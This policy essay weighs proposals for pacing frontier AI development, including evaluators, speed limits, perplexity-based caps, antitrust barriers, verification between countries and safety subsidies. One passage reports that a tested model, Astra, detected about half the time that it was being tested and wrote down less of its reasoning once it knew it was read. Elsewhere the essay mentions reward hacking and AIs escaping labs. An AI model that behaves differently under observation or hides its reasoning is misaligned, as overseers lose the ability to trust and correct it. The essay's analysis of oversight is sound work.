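*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which drew hostile replies from Washington and Beijing in September 2026, proposes three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Those governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as these can be verified. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators at once.

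Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argues that today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit therefore depends on what researchers learn in that time.

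Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither statement fully endorses the plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Both men were vague about the limit on speed, which matters most for the race. Evaluators can reassure rivals if the race is a stag hunt, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, only a change in the payoffs can end it. A limit on speed changes the payoffs if developers would lose more by breaking it than they would gain by racing.

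In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to Tech Trenches, the speed limit would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A developer that trained three such models a year would do its research without the newest one for half to three-quarters of the year. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own would reduce that to about 12 percent of the year.

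A compulsory wait would also make a small lead less valuable, because it would slow the self-improvement that might otherwise widen the lead.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan, of the American think tank Institute for Progress, and their colleagues prefer a narrower limit. Under their proposal, the government would specify when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, then give companies that pass this point incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the AI they already have. Companies could keep earning money while they held back, so restraint would cost them less, but they would still race if the incentives were worth less than what they could gain. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that even this kind of pacing would do more good than harm.

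*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, suggests that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers should pause related work too. A company that discovers a danger then doesn't fall behind its competitors by admitting it. But the scheme depends on how well the tests detect those abilities.

Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so bringing every company up to them would not be enough. In Gan's model, a one-year delay leaves the chance of catastrophe near one-half, which gives this objection some support, though the model starts from pessimistic assumptions.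 This result suggests that a rule should tie progress to what developers can show about safety, because a fixed delay may run out too soon.

### Audits without a speed limit

The American government has so far chosen audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

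Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to see that problems get fixed. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

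*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The audits could still catch failures that companies want to avoid anyway, such as agents that break into other firms' computers. But a company that passes them can develop AI as fast as it likes, and in Gan's model developers respond to better safety work by going faster.

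### What to limit

The signatories did agree to meet regularly and develop common standards. Altman and Brockman have since proposed one possible standard in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. It would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as people got better at controlling AI, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The test at the first limit would be whether people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that they often make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

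They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen; lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next piece an average probability of about 37, 40 and 45 percent. Those small gains brought very large changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. This means nobody can choose a limit by working out which dangers lie just beyond it.

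Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It describes a model after pretraining, and developers can make the model far more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI.

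| Model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score by any means. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' figures are hard to compare because companies divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

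A limit on perplexity would probably redirect the race more than slow it, because a competitor that can't use more of one input will use more of another. Kaplan would combine several checks, including scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and a waiting period before a model helps to build its successor. Companies would find this combination harder to game but also harder to agree on. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, but anyone with access to a company's records can verify the waiting period by counting days.

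### Why companies can't simply agree

Competition law is one reason Amodei wants the government's help. The Sherman Act forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a bare promise among competitors to produce less, which would be illegal whatever its purpose, or as a legitimate collaboration, in which case the court would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies would therefore be legally safer agreeing to fund safety research together while each set its own timetable, but that agreement would not change the race between them.

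Safety is a weak defense under US antitrust law for an agreement between competitors to limit competition. An engineers' society barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The public evidence of an agreement looks thin. Three rival executives endorsed the essay, but none of them named a rate of progress, as columnist Aditya Sinha points out in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express). Even so, the lawsuit gives executives a good reason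 not to meet and agree on a rate.

Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that developers could adopt individually, each committing itself to the common limits. But a company can withdraw its promise when a rival gets close, and a court might treat a series of matching promises as an agreement under antitrust law. Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some conversations about safety. This would let companies talk but wouldn't punish one that broke its promise. A law that set the pace of development would punish violators and also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

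### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Some critics think the plan is meant to create a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes it as a way to raise rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden it can bear and asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* compares Amodei's evaluators to the published prices that American railway cartels once lobbied for. Railways that all had to publish their rates could not secretly undercut one another.

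A safety agreement resembles a cartel in that both fail if members can cheat undetected, so the same inspections would serve both. Slower development would also save the leading companies a great deal of money.

Small developers could find the inspections expensive. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every four days in the first half of 2026, but nearly half of everything MiniMax was spending in 2025. A small developer wouldn't need as many evaluators, but it would probably pay more for them in proportion to its size.

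A speed limit, though, restrains the leaders most, because companies behind them can catch up while the leaders wait. Certificates are more open to abuse, since a newcomer would need one to compete with companies that had grown large without it. Sinha takes this danger seriously but also sees a flaw in the argument about regulatory capture. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them. The critics have a strong case against expensive rules for every developer, but their case against a limit that applies only at the frontier is weaker.

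### What evaluators can check

Companies will keep to a common pace only if they believe that their rivals are doing so. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help because they would see the work as it happened. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports him as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They could find out when a training run really started or whether someone had cut a safety test short.

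Anthropic's 14-day rule is harder to verify because it exempts safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what qualifies. An evaluator could see from the computer logs what the model was doing, but couldn't determine from them whether a project that made models both more obedient and more useful counted as safety research.

An evaluator inside a laboratory might notice within days that the company had sped up, well inside the time limits in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That helps rivals only if the evaluator is allowed to warn them, and a company worried about its secrets may not want that.

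Evaluators also need independence. Amodei compares them to the examiners who work inside banks, but regulators employ those examiners, whereas an AI company would invite and pay its own evaluators. According to The New Indian Express, the company would also keep a narrow power to redact their reports. The American Conservative reports that METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example, gets part of its funding from a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. None of this shows that any evaluator has been lenient, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to trust the reports, and it would have more reason to trust evaluators that neither company had hired.

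An evaluator changes the incentive to race only if a bad report has consequences, and even an honest evaluator may have no power to stop a release. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that when researchers tested Astra, the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

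A law could supply some of these. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries would cover models that rivals can't see, but the government would still need the power and the will to act on them.

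### Inside another country's data centres

Verification between countries is harder because nobody can send METR employees into a Chinese laboratory without Beijing's consent. Amodei's model for an international speed limit is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Sinha replies that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks just like one where a model is answering users' questions.

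The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a more modest precedent. It left out underground tests because countries couldn't detect them reliably from a distance. By the same logic, an early agreement on AI might cover the number of advanced chips or the size of data centres, but not what happens inside them.

A limit on the amount of computing in each training run would leave many models unrestricted. According to ITHome, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. California's law on frontier AI begins to apply at 10²⁶ operations. Limits on total computing would be harder to avoid, but they would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI.

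To enforce a limit on dangerous research, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Suppose every chip kept a record of its work that nobody could alter, and a government secretly used 1 percent of its declared chips to train a forbidden model. If inspectors examined 300 chips at random, they would find at least one of the guilty ones with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

Inspectors could police a huge number of declared chips by checking a few hundred. They would learn nothing about chips in undeclared data centres, and the records would have to reveal forbidden training without exposing the trade and military secrets that governments refuse inspections to protect. Fist and colleagues want governments to develop verification technology faster, so that countries that distrust each other can base an agreement on it.

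### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Until such inspections exist, American companies may have to slow down without knowing what Chinese ones are doing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers get much of their speed from following American ones, like a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They learn from American models' answers, and can buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price for it. The article therefore disputes the common assumption that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake American companies if they slowed down.

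Judging by release dates, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That alone should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers close about half of that gap by copying American models' answers.

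Each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute, so a large cut in compute can shorten the lead by a smaller proportion. If American companies gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to 8-fold. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, it would shrink by a quarter, from 13 months to just under 10, before accounting for any copying.

Holding finished models back from release might lose American laboratories even less ground to Chinese developers, who would have to wait for the models they learn from. But this delay doesn't slow research inside American laboratories, so it does little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI systems there.

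These estimates are rough, and Chinese developers could do more research of their own if the Americans gave them less to copy. The Americans probably wouldn't lose their lead by slowing down for some months, but they still could by pausing for several years. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a weak objection to the kind of pacing Amodei has proposed, but it remains an objection to the much longer delays in some of Gan's calculations.

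### Signals that cost something

A slowdown that preserves the American lead also preserves China's reason to fear it. A costly concession could reduce that fear. Suppose again that B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is greedy. If a frightened state would make some concession half the time and a greedy one only a tenth of the time, then after seeing it B should lower its estimate to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 5 percent.

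B's confidence in A rises from 80 percent to 95 percent, above the 92 percent that a vulnerable state needed in the earlier example about arming. Even a vulnerable B could now hold back, if a frightened A is certain to do the same.

The United States could, for instance, open one of its largest data centres to Chinese inspectors or accept a cap on its own computing. Either would be a convincing signal because the United States would be giving something up, but both would be dangerous if China turned out to be greedy. Governments can reduce the risk by starting small. Sinha describes four levels in Amodei's plan for coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Both countries would give up very little by banning such weapons, since neither wants terrorists to have them.

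The White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Agreeing to a hotline requires too little of either country to reveal its intentions, but the hotline could change what each believes about the technology. Sinha points out that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, whereas Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on incidents. Sharing evidence of a near-disaster is probably one of the easiest ways to weaken the incentive to race, provided that the other side doesn't dismiss it as a trick.

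Vaynman and Volpe use the term "AI cartel" for a group that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might, for example, keep military systems on separate hardware in separate buildings, so that inspectors could examine them without searching the rest of the economy.

This separation would be more expensive and slower for armed forces than adapting commercial models. Anyone could also adapt a freely downloadable model for military use without joining. The idea could make later agreements possible, but by itself gives no government a reason to slow down.

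### Threatening the other side's project

Other proposals rely on deterrence instead of reassurance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could hold states back without requiring them to trust each other.

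The threat of sabotage weakens the incentive to race. In the earlier example of two countries, each project carried a 5 percent risk, defeat meant a loss of 50, and a country gained 4.5 by racing alone. If sabotage would end its project and do damage worth 10, racing alone would stop being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage passed 31 percent.

The threat of sabotage has to be much stronger to end a race than to prevent one. If the rival is already racing, stopping means near-certain defeat, so a country would keep going until the chance of sabotage passed 71 percent.

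Threatening sabotage also has a drawback that these numbers don't include. To be ready to carry it out, a government has to break into its rival's networks in peacetime, and the rival can't easily tell this from preparation for war. The rival may respond by hiding its data centres, spreading them out or hurrying to finish before an attack comes. The threat was meant to prevent such haste, and hidden data centres would make inspections harder.

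Nuclear deterrence has a clear threshold, since everyone knows when a bomb has gone off. AI improves gradually, so each government would have to guess when the other's project had gone too far. A government might still want some ability to respond to a reckless project as a last resort, but relying on that ability would deepen the security dilemma.

### Paying for safety

A subsidy addresses a different part of the problem, which is that some of safety's benefits go to other people. In the earlier example of two firms, a subsidy of 0.12 for each percentage point of research compute used for safety would lead both to choose 80 percent, the share they would jointly prefer. If the government paid it on every point, each firm would receive 9.6, more than the 8.8 it earned from everything else.

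A tax of 0.12 on each percentage point of capability research would have the same effect on the firms' choices as the subsidy. At 80 percent safety, the tax would raise 2.4 from each firm, whereas the subsidy would cost 9.6 per firm. Each firm would still end up with 6.4 after the tax, compared with 1.6 in the race. Companies would surely fight a tax harder than a subsidy. Either policy would also need a reliable way to tell safety research from capability research, which no government now has, because companies paid for safety work will find ways to label other work as safety research.

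Plain grants are easier to give but raise safety spending less. If a company spends $430 million a year on safety and receives a $100 million grant for it, it can cut its own contribution by $100 million and spend that money on capabilities. To prevent this, the government could require the company to maintain its own spending, or it could fund outside researchers instead.

A government can also give the results of publicly funded research to everyone, including rival states. An AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too, so the United States has good reason to help prevent an escape. Sharing research requires no inspections or trust. A government would want to hold back methods that also make models more capable, but it could share ways to detect deception or to secure a laboratory against the AI agents working in it.

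Shared safety research could reduce the danger from every competitor without slowing any of them, which makes it attractive to a government determined to win. For the same reason, it does not reduce the competition itself. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a modest improvement in safety could even lead states to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

### If safety cost no speed

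If AI did most safety research quickly and cheaply, and that research no longer competed with capability research for compute, developers would have no reason to skimp on it. Each project in the two-country example might then become much less likely to cause a catastrophe. The table adds a perfectly safe technology to two of the earlier cases, with the loss from defeat still at 50.

| Chance that each project causes a catastrophe | Neither races | Only A races | Both race | Only B races |
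|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −48.8 | −60 |
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −27.8 | −52.5 |
| None | 0 | 10 | −20 | −50 |

A lower risk makes racing far less disastrous but restraint harder. The game is a stag hunt when the risk is 20 percent, but a prisoner's dilemma when it is 5 percent or when the technology is perfectly safe. Each side still races for fear of the other, and both end up with a payoff of −20 when they could have had 0.

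Companies are in a better position than states. If the losing company misses out only on the prize and there is no danger of catastrophe, two racing companies can each expect to earn 5, and their race is ordinary competition. Free safety would therefore solve most of the problem between companies, but it would leave the older security dilemma between states, because a government could still use a perfectly controlled AI against a neighbour.
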